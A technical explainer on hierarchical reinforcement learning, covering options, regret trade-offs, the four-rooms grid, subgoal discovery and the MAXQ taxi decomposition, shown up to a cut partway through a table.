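# Hierarchical reinforcement learning for open-world tasks: how subtasks help and where they stop generalising

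## Hierarchical reinforcement learning and open-world tasks

Hierarchical reinforcement learning trains a computer program to carry out long tasks by dividing them into subtasks, each with its own goal or reward and its own stopping point. A high-level policy chooses which subtask to run next, and a low-level policy carries it out one small action at a time. Researchers have developed the idea since the early 1990s, at first in small mazes and later in simulated robots, video games and real homes. It appeals most for long tasks where success is rare, because ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with them. Getting subtasks learned in one setting to work in another is a separate, harder problem.

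### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the program that learns) repeatedly observes the state of its environment, picks an action, receives a number called the reward and moves to a new state. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent in state 65 that takes action 2, earns 7 units and lands in state 15. When it later takes action 2 in state 65 again, it earns 5 units and lands in state 44, because both the reward and the next state depend partly on chance. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been best, unlike in supervised learning, where a program learns from examples with the right answers attached.

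An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it observes, and is now usually a neural network. A flat agent has a single policy that chooses every primitive action directly. A primitive action is the smallest thing the agent can do in one step, such as pressing a key or turning a joint.

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a) and a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. An agent that sees only part of the state, as a player does in a first-person game, may also need memory.

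Most methods give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away has about 0.004%. The quantity 1/(1 − γ), here 100 steps, roughly measures how far ahead the agent looks.

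The value of a state is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to. An agent that does not know the transition function T can still estimate the value function V from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate for the old state towards r + γV(s′), the reward it just received plus its discounted current estimate for the new state. This method, called temporal-difference learning, spreads information about a reward back to the states that led to it.

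Exploration and credit assignment are difficulties throughout reinforcement learning. Exploration means trying actions with unknown results instead of actions already known to bring reward. The most common method, ε-greedy, takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random one with some small probability ε. Credit assignment means working out which of many earlier actions led to a delayed reward. Kaelbling and colleagues call it the biggest problem a reinforcement-learning agent faces.

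### Why long tasks are hard

The Gradient's *The Promise of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* uses a beef bourguignon recipe as an example. A cook who reads that four carrots need slicing does not want instructions for each muscle, but a flat agent works at that level. Suppose a kitchen robot chooses one movement per second for three hours and is rewarded only when somebody tastes the stew. Its horizon, the number of decisions between the start of the task and the outcome, is 10,800.

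A robot that moves at random will almost never make a stew, so it will almost never receive the reward it is supposed to learn from. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) illustrates this problem with the combination lock, a chain of H states in which a good action moves the agent one state forward and a bad action ends the attempt. The only reward is at the end of the chain. With two actions per state, a random attempt succeeds about once in 2ᴴ tries, or once in a million for a chain of 20. Until the first success, every action looks equally worthless, so ε-greedy has no basis for choosing between them, and its losses grow exponentially with H. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) attributes this inefficiency to random perturbation, which ignores how uncertain the agent is about each action. It proposes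 exploring with a plan that spans many steps, so hierarchy is not the only possible remedy.

Suppose the robot does produce a good stew. It must then find out which of its 10,800 movements mattered. At γ = 0.99, the reward has shrunk to almost nothing when it reaches the first half hour, when the meat browned. Raising γ to 0.9999 preserves about a third of the reward, but as γ approaches 1, learning slows and errors accumulate.

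Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, measured how errors accumulate in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without exploring. They gave four standard methods up to one billion recorded steps, a thousand times the usual amount, on four hard simulated robotics tasks. None solved all the tasks, and all failed completely on one that required moving many cubes in sequence. Networks with up to 591 million parameters did not master the tasks either. Park and colleagues favour the explanation that temporal-difference learning corrects each estimate with the next, which is itself slightly wrong, so errors accumulate along the chain. In a combination lock of 256 to 4,096 states, a learner that looked one step ahead at each update deteriorated faster with length than one that looked 64 steps ahead, although both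 had the same solution to learn.

These conditions were idealised, with exact state information instead of camera images and no goals outside the range of the recordings. The result therefore isolates the horizon's effect but is a poor guide to how a robot would perform in a kitchen. Some of the remedies that worked, such as updating over several steps at a time, involve no subtasks, so hierarchy is one of several ways to shorten the chain.

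### Options

The most widely used formal account of a subtask is the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) introduced in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set I, the states in which the option may start;
- a policy π, which chooses actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition β, which gives for each state the probability that the option ends there.

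An option for opening a door, for example, may start in any state where a door is present. Its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option ends when the door is open. At each step, the policy picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the termination condition β determines whether the option stops there or the policy picks again. A primitive action counts as an option that always lasts one step, so an agent can choose between "open the door" and "move one finger" on equal terms.

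The high-level policy selects one of the options that may start in the current state, waits for it to end, and selects another. This hand-off between subtasks can fail if an option ends in a state from which the next cannot start. An option may also end at the wrong time. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026), which describes an agent for the game Minecraft, notes that stopping too early leaves a subtask unfinished, while stopping too late wastes actions and may undo progress. Sutton and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which the agent reconsiders its choice at every step and drops the current option whenever choosing again has a higher value than continuing. This agent does at least as well as one that always waits for the option to end.

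Swapping actions for options changes the mathematical problem. Options last for different lengths of time, so the high-level policy no longer faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Sutton and colleagues prove that it faces a semi-Markov decision process, the same model with decisions of variable duration, whatever fixed set of options the agent has. This result matters because the established learning rules carry over with one adjustment. When option o starts in state s, runs for k steps, collects discounted reward r and ends in s′, the agent updates its estimate Q of the option's value by

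Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

where α is the size of the correction and the maximum runs over the options available in s′. A single update carries credit back across all k steps. If the stew takes twelve options, the high-level policy has a horizon of 12 instead of 10,800. The low-level policies still have to learn their parts, about 900 movements each on average, and for that they commonly have an option reward: a separate reward that trains one subtask's policy, such as a point for holding the knife or for leaving no carrot whole.

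Goal-conditioned policies are easy to confuse with options. A goal-conditioned policy is one network that receives a goal along with the state and tries to reach it. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, treats goals as one way of labelling options, since each goal can have its own reward and its own ending. But a goal-conditioned policy that receives only the final goal is still a flat agent. The standard methods that failed in the experiments of Park and colleagues were of this type. They were given the exact final goal but failed because it was too far away. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) describes a related weakness, in which the goal carries less information about the right next action as the horizon grows, and the policy comes to rely on irrelevant features of the state. The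 agent becomes hierarchical when a higher level gives the policy a sequence of nearer goals.

The other closely related idea is a plain sequence of instructions. A written recipe names the steps but can't perform them. A fixed list of movements can be performed, but it runs the same way whatever happens. An option's policy chooses each action based on the current state, so the robot can adjust its grip if a carrot rolls away, and a high-level policy can pick a different next step if the wine has run out. A language model that writes out a list of steps is therefore only part of a hierarchical agent. When it chooses subtasks for a low-level policy to carry out, it serves as a high-level policy, known as a planner.

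### What hierarchy is for, and what it costs

The Gradient's article and the overview by Klissarov and colleagues give the same three reasons to expect hierarchy to help. First, the high-level policy makes fewer decisions, so it is easier to work out which ones led to an outcome. Second, exploration improves because the agent tries whole behaviours and can aim for intermediate states that are easier to reach than the final one. Third, skills learned for one task can be reused in another, as chopping is in many recipes.

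The combination lock shows how large the gain in exploration can be. Suppose a 20-step lock is divided into four stretches of five steps, with an option reward at the end of each. Random actions complete a stretch about once in 32 tries. An agent that masters each stretch before starting the next needs about 128 tries in all, compared with about a million without the division. The saving comes entirely from the three intermediate rewards, and a designer or an algorithm must first work out where to put them.

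In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) credited exploration, out of the three reasons, with most of the benefit they observed. Klissarov and colleagues add two other benefits. Planning gets easier because a model that predicts where an option will end covers the same horizon in fewer steps and so accumulates less error. People may also find it easier to follow an agent that reports "reach the stairs" than one that reports forces at its joints.

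However, the overview also describes a trade-off between performance (how much reward the agent finally earns), sample efficiency (how much experience it needs) and computational efficiency (how much computation it needs). Hierarchical agents typically give up some performance to learn from less experience. They can lose performance because a fixed set of options may exclude the best policy, which primitive actions can always express. For example, a ready-made skill for opening doors saves much learning, but it doesn't work on a door that sticks and has to be pushed and jiggled.

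Hierarchy can reduce or increase computation. A robot that plans over a handful of skills searches far less than one that plans over motor commands. But choosing a skill may take a lot of computation, for instance when the planner is a language model that reasons at length before each choice. Running each skill for many steps reduces the computation per step, but makes the robot slower to respond when conditions change.

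Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering how a task divides into subtasks can take more experience and more computation than solving it with a flat agent. The extra effort is worthwhile if the agent will face many related tasks, or if it can get the subtasks from recorded data or a pretrained model. For one narrow task it may never be worthwhile, and a division that fits the problem badly can slow learning down. A task's length is therefore a weak argument for hierarchy unless the task also has parts that recur.

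### What makes a world open

Much of machine learning assumes that all the categories and kinds of data a system will meet are known and fixed during training. *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Direction* (2025) calls this the closed-world assumption. Chess satisfies this assumption. An open world is large, varied and only partly visible, and no list made in advance covers all its tasks and objects. Minecraft comes close to this, with its generated landscapes and freedom to pursue any project, and so does an ordinary home.

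Agents in open worlds can meet unexpected situations. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme on these called SAIL-ON, which defined novelty as situations that violate the stated or unstated assumptions in an agent's model of the world. *NovPhy* (2023), a test of physical reasoning, uses the same definition. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) notes that such situations are ordinary, giving the examples of plumbing that stops working and a car that breaks down.

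Asking whether an agent generalises in such a world is too vague. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that generalisation covers a class of problems, and that improving it for one kind of change could harm it for another. Five kinds of change matter most for agents built from subtasks.

| Change | What differs from training | For the kitchen robot |
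|---|---|---|
| New layout | Where things are; the subtasks and rules stay the same | The same stew in a stranger's kitchen |
| New combination of known subtasks | Which practised subtasks the task needs, or their order | A curry that needs only chopping, frying and simmering |
| Longer task | How many subtasks follow one another | A four-course dinner |
| Subtask never trained | At least one necessary step has no practised policy | A pie, for a robot that has never rolled out pastry |
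| Changed rules | What actions do, or what earns reward | An induction hob on which the copper pan stays cold |

Researchers test new layouts most routinely. In Procgen, a set of games with automatically generated levels, the standard procedure is to train on 200 levels of a game and test on the full range. The next two kinds of change, recombining known parts and going beyond the length seen in training, correspond to distinctions that Kirk and colleagues take from research on language. In their example, a robot that has learned to stack blocks must build a new arrangement or a taller one. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) reproduces the SAIL-ON programme's classification of novelty, in which changed rules have their own level as global constraints that affect everything in the environment. The table has no row for new objects because their effect depends on how the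 agent must handle them. Replacing a red pan with a blue one hardly matters, but a pressure cooker may require a subtask that the robot has never practised.

Different changes to a task affect different parts of a hierarchy. An unfamiliar kitchen mostly tests the low-level policies, which must find the knife in another drawer. A new dish made from familiar steps tests the high-level policy. Longer tasks require more reliable subtasks. If each subtask succeeds 95% of the time and failures can't be repaired, a sequence of ten succeeds about 60% of the time and a sequence of fifty about 8%. When a necessary subtask has no trained policy, the agent can't carry it out even if the planner correctly selects it. Changed rules can disrupt both levels, since options no longer end in the states the high-level policy relies on.

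How an agent is tested matters as much as how the test setting differs from training. Kirk and colleagues study the zero-shot case, in which the agent gets no further training in the new setting. The test is easier if the agent can practise there first. They also define a generalisation gap, the reward in training minus the reward in testing, but caution against relying on it alone, because an agent that acts at random in both settings has a gap of zero.

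Hierarchical agents also differ in where their subtasks come from. A person may write them, as the programmer does in MAXQ, an early method for multi-level task hierarchies. They may come from a dataset of recorded behaviour, or from a language model trained on text about the task. The agent may also discover them through its own experience, which is the most ambitious approach and the least settled. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) reports that later methods learn some of the goals that were predefined in early ones, but that building a lifelong repertoire of skills with high-level planning on top remains an open problem.

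Where the subtasks come from affects how much a result proves. Whoever placed the three intermediate rewards in the combination lock had already solved most of the exploration problem, so a flat agent without those rewards has less information to work with. The source of the subtasks also gives a first hint of where an agent will fail. Handwritten subtasks cover what their author foresaw, and subtasks taken from recordings cover what the people in them did. A language model can propose a subtask for almost any situation, including many that no low-level policy has practised.

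## Four rooms: when subtasks save experience

The best-known test of options is a small grid world that Sutton and colleagues presented alongside their definition. Walls split the grid into four rooms, and a one-cell doorway joins each room to each of its two neighbours. The agent can move one cell up, down, left or right. It moves in the chosen direction two-thirds of the time and otherwise slips in one of the other three. If a wall blocks the move, the agent stays where it is. It earns a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing anywhere else, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

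Each room has two options, one leading to each of its doorways, for eight in all. An option can start in any cell of its room or in the doorway it doesn't lead to. Its policy takes the shortest path to the target doorway while avoiding the other one, and the option ends once the agent is outside the room. Sutton and colleagues wrote these policies by hand, so their experiments measure what an agent gains from having good subtasks.

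### Spreading value room by room

An agent that knows how its world works can compute values without moving. Value iteration does this in sweeps, each recalculating the value of every cell using the values from the previous sweep.

If the goal is one of the doorways, it starts with a value of 1 and every other cell starts at 0. With primitive moves, the first sweep changes only the cells next to the goal. Each has a two-in-three chance of stepping onto it, so its value becomes 0.9 × 2/3 × 1 = 0.6. In the second sweep, cells two steps away get 0.9 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.36. Each sweep extends the nonzero values by only one cell, so most of the grid is still at zero after two sweeps.

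With options, each sweep applies the same rule to whole walks:

V(s) = maxₒ [ r(s, o) + Σ p(s, o, s′) V(s′) ]

Here r(s, o) is the discounted reward that the agent collects while option o runs, and p(s, o, s′) is the probability that the option ends in s′, discounted by γᵏ if it ends after k steps. If moves never slipped, an option that started five cells from its doorway would have p = 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. One sweep would give that cell its correct value, whereas primitive moves would need five sweeps.

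The first sweep with options therefore reaches every cell in the two rooms that adjoin the goal, including the doorways on their far sides. The second sweep starts from those doorways and covers the remaining two rooms, which gives the planner an optimal route from every cell. Each sweep also took less computation in this case, because each cell had two options instead of four moves, and each option had two possible outcomes instead of four.

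A goal in a doorway is ideal for doorway options, so Sutton and colleagues also tested a goal inside a room, two steps from the nearest doorway. Doorway options alone can't solve this version because none of them ends at the goal. With both moves and options, values spread cell by cell for two sweeps until they reached a doorway, then room by room. By the fourth sweep, values were nearly correct across the whole grid, while moves alone would have spread them only to cells within about three steps of the goal.

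These savings are in computation, because the planner received an accurate model of every option in advance. To test whether options also save experience, Sutton and colleagues ran Q-learning, which estimates the value of each choice by trial and error, with a random choice one time in ten. Agents with doorway options reached the goal much sooner than agents without them, even in the first episode. When the goal lay inside a room, however, agents restricted to doorway options did worse than the others in the end. At best, they ran back and forth between doorways and occasionally landed on the goal by accident.

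### The regret equation

Regret puts the early gain and the later loss on one scale. It is the reward that the best possible policy would have earned over some period, minus the reward that the agent actually earned while it was learning. Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, proved that the regret of an agent that chooses only among options splits exactly into two parts:

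Regret(M, T) = Regret(M_O, n) + T × (ρ* − ρ*_O)

- M is the original problem, and T is the number of primitive steps the agent has taken in it.
- M_O is the shortened problem, in which the agent chooses only among options, and n is the number of options it has run in those T steps.
- ρ* is the best average reward per step that any policy can earn in the original problem.
- ρ*_O is the best average reward per step that the agent can earn by choosing among its options.

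Regret(M_O, n) is the reward the agent loses while learning which options to choose, compared with the best use of those same options. This loss is usually smaller than a flat agent's because n is much smaller than T. The rest is the expressiveness gap, the reward per step that the agent misses even if it chooses options perfectly. The gap is zero if the options can reproduce the best policy, and it is never negative. Learning doesn't reduce it, so its total grows in proportion to the number of steps.

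Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) restate the equation in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* to justify a new kind of agent, which they tested on the dungeon game NetHack. The agent's high-level policy can blend several option rewards in any proportion instead of picking one, so a few rewards produce many more behaviours and the gap shrinks.

An invented example shows how the two parts trade off. A good flat learner's regret typically grows with the square root of the number of steps, T, so let it be 20√T. With options, let the part of regret due to learning be 5√T, a quarter as much. *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning* (Drappo, Restelli and Metelli, 2024) derives a bound that gives this ratio when options last 16 steps on average and there are as many options as primitive actions. Let the gap be 0.01 per step.

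| Steps T | Flat regret | Learning cost with options | Cost of the gap | Total with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| 562,500 | 15,000 | 3,750 | 5,625 | 9,375 |
| 2,250,000 | 30,000 | 7,500 | 22,500 | 30,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 63,200 | 15,800 | 100,000 | 115,800 |

The agent with options leads until 15√T = 0.01T, which happens at 2.25 million steps. Its lead peaks at about 560,000 steps, and after the crossing it keeps falling further behind. If the gap were 0.001 per step instead of 0.01, the crossing would come a hundred times later, at 225 million steps. A comparison that stops early can therefore favour options that would do worse over a longer run, though those options may still be the right choice for an agent that can gather only limited experience.

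An agent can remove the gap by keeping its primitive actions alongside its options. In the four-rooms grid, agents with both could still learn the best route to the goal inside a room. But having both gives an agent more choices to learn about, so learning may take longer.

### Correct options that slow learning

*The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008) used the same four rooms with slightly more reliable moves and put the goal near the far corner of the last room. One agent had only primitive moves. Another also had four options, each of which followed the optimal path to one doorway from anywhere in the grid. Averaged over 50 runs, the agent with options learned more slowly, even though its options were correct and it could still represent an optimal policy.

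The cause was exploration. As in the combination lock, the agent chooses at random until it first finds the goal. Whenever it chooses an option, it walks to a doorway, and every doorway is at least five steps from the goal. To reach the goal, it must then choose at least five single-step moves in a row. With four moves and about four options available, it chooses five moves in a row roughly once in 30 tries, and most such runs go in the wrong direction. The chance of a long enough run shrinks exponentially as the goal gets further from the doorways.

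Sutton and colleagues saw the opposite result in nearly the same grid, most likely because of where the goal was. It was either in a doorway or two steps from one, where an agent that keeps returning to doorways has a good chance of finding it. Their options also led only to the doorways of the agent's current room.

Jong and colleagues found two ways to make the options useful. One agent received them only after 20 episodes, when it already had rough values for the cells around the goal, and then quickly reached the optimal policy. Another had them from the start but could not use them in the goal's room, and it learned faster than the flat agent throughout. The second method requires knowing which room holds the goal. Both methods restrict when or where an option can start, although a programmer would normally want a skill to be as widely available as possible.

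Jong and colleagues also questioned where earlier gains had come from. Many methods create an option in the middle of training and learn its policy by experience replay, which updates the estimates again from stored experience. They gave one agent the four correct doorways after 20 episodes and let it build options this way. A second agent created no options and replayed its stored experience with the same number of updates. Both improved equally, so an experiment that compares the first kind of agent only with plain Q-learning may credit subtasks with the benefit of replay.

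Another experiment replaced random exploration with optimism. The agent first assumes that every choice is as good as possible, and it abandons a choice only after trying it often enough to learn otherwise. Optimism kept the agent from returning to doorways indefinitely, but it also removed any benefit from the options. Three agents learned at the same speed because each had to rule out every inferior move in every cell, even though one had an option that led straight to the goal from every cell.

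Options helped an agent most clearly when they replaced primitive moves. An agent that used only options in the first three rooms and only primitive moves in the last one learned very quickly. It had to learn about individual moves in 24 cells instead of 104. But it again needed a designer who knew where the goal was.

Options can also be too long. Fruit and Lazaric tested an open grid of d by d cells with four options, each of which moved the agent in one direction for a random number of steps between one and m. As m grew, regret relative to a flat learner fell, then rose until the agent did worse with options than without them. The best m increased roughly with the square root of d. These options could end after a single step, so the agent could still reach any cell easily.

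When every option walks exactly m steps, the agent can still reach the target as fast as before, so the gap stays at zero. But the agent may be unable to move directly from one cell to the next. The longest journey between any two states, which Fruit and Lazaric call the diameter, grows by a factor of 1 + m², or 17 for options of four steps. A larger diameter makes a world harder to explore, so no value of m meets their condition for an improvement. Their guarantee also requires that an option never visits the same cell twice while it runs. Whether options that can loop slow learning, or only give a worse result in the proof, remained an open question.

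### Rooms that repeat

With only four rooms, an agent has little chance to reuse what it learns. In *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020) analysed worlds in which the same small problem occurs many times, such as a building with many similar floors, each with many similar rooms, where a robot collects rubbish.

Wen and colleagues' proof divides the states into blocks, such as rooms. M is the number of states in the largest block, counting the exit states just outside it, and K is the number of kinds of block. Two blocks are of the same kind if their states match one to one, with the same transitions and rewards. The learner uses posterior sampling. In each episode, it draws a model of the world from its current beliefs, computes and follows the best policy for that model, and then updates its beliefs. A standard bound on this learner's regret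 is proportional to |S|, the total number of states. For a learner that knows the blocks and their kinds, Wen and colleagues replace |S| with M√K.

In a building of 100 rooms, each with 25 cells and up to four exits, |S| is 2,500 and M is 29. If all the rooms are alike, the regret bound goes from being proportional to 2,500 to being proportional to 29. With four kinds of room, the second figure is 58. The saving comes partly from having fewer distinct states to learn about and partly from knowing that a move inside a room can lead only to another cell of that room or to one of its exits. Because the bounds are upper limits on regret, their ratio is only a guide to the actual saving.

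The learner in this proof needs less experience because it knows that the rooms repeat, and this holds even if it computes an ordinary flat policy. Wen and colleagues use options to reduce computation. Their planner solves each kind of room a few times, with different values assumed for its exits, and then plans over exits alone. This works best when rooms are small and have few exits. If the assumed values are poor, the planner loses a little reward in every episode, so its total loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes, as the loss from the expressiveness gap does.

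The proof assumes that the agent knows from the start how the world divides into blocks and which blocks match. Wen and colleagues expect the results to extend to blocks that are only similar, but they leave that for later work.

### Learning both levels at once

A more realistic agent has to learn its low-level policies as well as choose among them. The simplest plan is to learn every option first and then learn to combine them. Drappo, Metelli and Restelli (2023), in *An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms*, found that this plan's regret grows with the number of episodes to the power 2/3. A good flat learner's regret grows with the square root, so it is eventually lower. Their 2024 algorithm instead alternates between training the high-level policy and training the low-level ones, keeping the other level fixed and doubling the length of each round. This restores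 square-root growth, but the bound includes a multiplier for each level, and nobody has bounded the size of these multipliers in general.

Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, train both levels in parallel and measure sample complexity. This is the number of episodes an algorithm needs before it can stop and return a policy that is, with high probability, within a small margin ε of the best. For tasks with a single reward at the goal, the numbers grow in proportion to

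- R · S · A · (N · H)² / ε² for the flat version of the algorithm, and
- S · A · (N · H)² / ε² for the hierarchical version,

where R is the number of rooms, S the number of cells in a room, A the number of actions, N the number of subtasks in an episode and H the number of steps in a subtask. The number of rooms drops out of the hierarchical formula. Because every room obeys the same rules, a step in one room teaches the agent about all of them. The algorithm also computes where a subtask will end from its model of single steps, so it doesn't need to sample the results of whole subtasks separately.

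When rewards are scattered along the way, the hierarchical bound has an extra factor of H² and is smaller than the flat bound only if R exceeds H². For subtasks of ten steps, that means more than 100 rooms.

In experiments with rooms of three by three cells, Jonsson and colleagues varied the number of rooms from 4 to 324. The flat algorithm became too slow to run at 121 rooms. The hierarchical algorithm's stopping time grew with the square root of the number of rooms, which is better than the proof guarantees. With few rooms, the hierarchical algorithm found a good enough policy sooner than the flat one but took longer to confirm that it was good enough. The experiments used three random seeds and moves that never slipped, and the appendix includes noisier versions.

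The proof assumes that any low-level policy that earns almost as much option reward as the best one also ends in almost the same places and collects almost the same task reward. This condition can easily fail. Suppose an option earns 1 for leaving by the left door and 0.99 for leaving by the right door. A policy that always leaves by the right door is nearly optimal for the option reward, but it ends in a different room. In all the examples known to satisfy the condition, the best policy for each option always ends in one particular state, such as when walking to a doorway with every move going in the intended direction.

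The agent must also know the division into rooms and the option rewards, and all the rooms must have the same rules. It learns the best policy that the hierarchy allows, which may be worse than the best flat policy. Jonsson and colleagues raise the possibility that hierarchy saves experience only when each subtask is to reach a definite goal, but they leave the question open.

### How agents find doorways

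All these proofs assume that the agent already knows where the rooms are. An agent that must find its own subtasks usually looks for bottlenecks, the few states that connect internally well-connected regions. Doorways are the standard example, since any route between opposite corners of the four rooms passes through at least two doorways.

Researchers have tried to find bottlenecks by looking for states that appear often in successful episodes, or for states after which the agent tends to see unfamiliar ones. Another method records every observed transition as a link in a graph and splits the graph into clusters with few links between them. The states where clusters meet become subgoals. The agent then trains an option's policy for each subgoal, using a reward for reaching it.

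Each method needs experience before it can save any. Counting successes requires successes, which are rare in a long task with a single reward. Clustering requires the agent to have already walked through most of the rooms. Jong and colleagues describe this problem in their own grid, where the useful options spared the agent from exploring three rooms in detail, but an agent would have to explore those rooms to discover the options.

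Chua, Lei and Lee (2021), in *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, spread this effort over several related tasks. In their main example, gates connect four rooms and are open in some tasks and closed in others. Moves inside a room work the same way in every task, so an exit is a place where the outcome of a move differs between tasks. Their algorithm solves each training task, then plans it again as if one gate behaved as it did in a different task. If the new plan is worth more than the original, the algorithm treats that gate as a candidate exit and sends the agent to check it.

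This method recovers the hierarchy in a number of steps proportional to T · K · S, while learning every transition in every task takes a number proportional to T · S² · A. Here T is the number of training tasks, K the number of exits, S the number of states and A the number of actions. For one family of later tasks, the gain from knowing the exits is exponential in the horizon, much as it was for the combination lock. The guarantee holds only if the training tasks make every exit matter, since an agent can't discover an exit it never has a reason to use.

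Learning every transition is feasible in a grid like four rooms, which has 104 cells and an S² · A of about 43,000. If the agent can also carry any combination of 20 items, the state has to include what it is carrying, so the 104 cells become 109 million states and S² · A rises to about 5 × 10¹⁶. Learning every transition is harder still in a game that the agent sees through a camera, because two views of the same doorway are rarely identical. A graph with one node per view may contain almost no state that the agent has visited twice, which leaves nothing to cluster. Even the less demanding method of Chua and colleagues needs at least as many steps as there are states.

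A transition graph also describes only the world it came from. The doorway options in the four-rooms grid are tables with one entry per cell. They remain useful when the goal moves, provided the agent keeps its primitive actions. But if a doorway moved two cells along the wall, the same tables would steer the agent into the wall. Jong and colleagues suggested that a useful option should generalise from earlier experience, so that an agent that has explored several empty rooms learns simply to pass through the next one. Such an agent would need to recognise an empty room it had never seen, which it can't do from a list of visited cells.

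## The taxi problem: a multi-level task hierarchy

The state of a world often includes details, such as the items an agent is carrying, that rarely affect how it should walk to a door. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, proposed a method called MAXQ that exploits this. A programmer divides a task into several levels of subtasks, and the agent learns each subtask from only the parts of the state that matter to it. Dietterich explained the method with a small taxi problem, which later researchers adopted as a common test.

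### The taxi and its subtasks

A taxi drives on a grid of five by five cells with a few walls. Four cells are special locations: red, green, blue and yellow. In each episode, the taxi starts in a random cell. The passenger's starting location and destination are each chosen at random from the four special locations, and may be the same. The taxi must drive to the passenger, pick them up, drive to the destination and drop them off.

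The agent has six primitive actions: four moves, a pickup and a putdown. It loses 1 point for every action, earns 20 for a delivery, and loses 10 for trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place. Driving into a wall leaves the taxi where it was and still loses 1 point. The agent doesn't discount later rewards (γ = 1). There are 500 states, given 25 taxi positions, five passenger positions (four locations or in the taxi) and four destinations.

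Dietterich divided the task into four kinds of subtask:

- **Root** is the whole task. It can run Get or Put.
- **Get** ends when the passenger is in the taxi. It can run the pickup action or Navigate, with the passenger's location as the target.
- **Put** ends when the passenger is at the destination. It can run the putdown action or Navigate, with the destination as the target.
- **Navigate(t)** ends when the taxi is at location t. It can run the four moves.

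The resulting task graph shows which subtasks may call which others. Unlike a subtask graph, it doesn't fix their order. Root, Get and Put each have a high-level policy, and Navigate has a low-level one. Calls work as they do in a computer program. For example, Root calls Get, Get calls Navigate(red), and when Navigate ends, control returns to Get. If a subtask ends early, everything below it stops too.

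The agent learns the policies for these subtasks itself, whereas the doorway options had handwritten policies. For each subtask, the programmer writes only the conditions under which it ends, the actions it may use, and an option reward that ranks the states in which it can end. Dietterich calls this a pseudo-reward, and in his experiments it was usually 0 for a successful ending and a large penalty, such as −100, for any other.

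### Splitting the value

Let V(i, s) be the reward that the agent can expect from the moment subtask i starts in state s until it ends. Suppose that i begins by running action a, which may be a primitive action or another subtask. It takes k steps and leaves the world in state s′. The rewards then split in two at the hand-off. Those from the first k steps add up, on average, to V(a, s), the value of a itself. The rest is the reward for finishing i afterwards, which Dietterich calls the completion function, C:

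Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

C(i, s, a) = Σ P(s′, k | s, a) γᵏ V(i, s′)

Here P(s′, k | s, a) is the probability that action a ends in s′ after k steps. The value V(i, s) is the largest Q(i, s, a) among the actions available to i. If a is a subtask, the same equation splits V(a, s) again, and so on until it reaches a primitive action, whose value is its expected immediate reward.

For example, suppose the taxi is one cell south of red, where the passenger is waiting to go to blue. The best plan takes one move, a pickup, seven more moves and a putdown. These ten actions cost 10 points and the delivery earns 20, so the state is worth 10. MAXQ builds this number from four terms:

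| Term | What it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V(North, s) | The move onto red | −1 |
| C(Navigate(red), s, North) | The rest of the drive to red | 0 |
| C(Get, s, Navigate(red)) | Picking up the passenger | −1 |
| C(Root, s, Get) | The delivery: 20 minus eight actions | 12 |
| V(Root, s) | The whole task | 10 |

The same arithmetic gives C(Root, s, Get). Once the passenger is in the taxi, the drive to blue is worth −7 and the putdown 19. No subtasks remain after Put, so the total is 12.

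The agent learns the completion values from experience. Whenever an action a ends, it updates the subtask that called it:

C(i, s, a) ← C(i, s, a) + α [ γᵏ V(i, s′) − C(i, s, a) ]

All levels learn at the same time, so the lower policies are still changing when the higher ones start to learn. Dietterich proved that the values still converge, provided that the agent keeps trying every action while gradually settling on the best ones. Option rewards would distort the totals, so the algorithm keeps a second set of completion values that includes them and uses it only to choose actions inside the subtask.

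### What each subtask can ignore

On its own, splitting the value this way increases the number of table entries. A flat learner needs 3,000, one for each of six actions in each of 500 states. MAXQ needs 14,000, mainly because Navigate has a separate table for each of its four targets. State abstraction, which leaves out the parts of the state that don't affect a subtask, reduces this to 632.

| Part of the hierarchy | Entries without abstraction | Entries with abstraction |
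|---|---|---|
| Six primitive actions | 3,000 | 8 |
| Navigate | 8,000 | 400 |
| Get | 1,000 | 104 |
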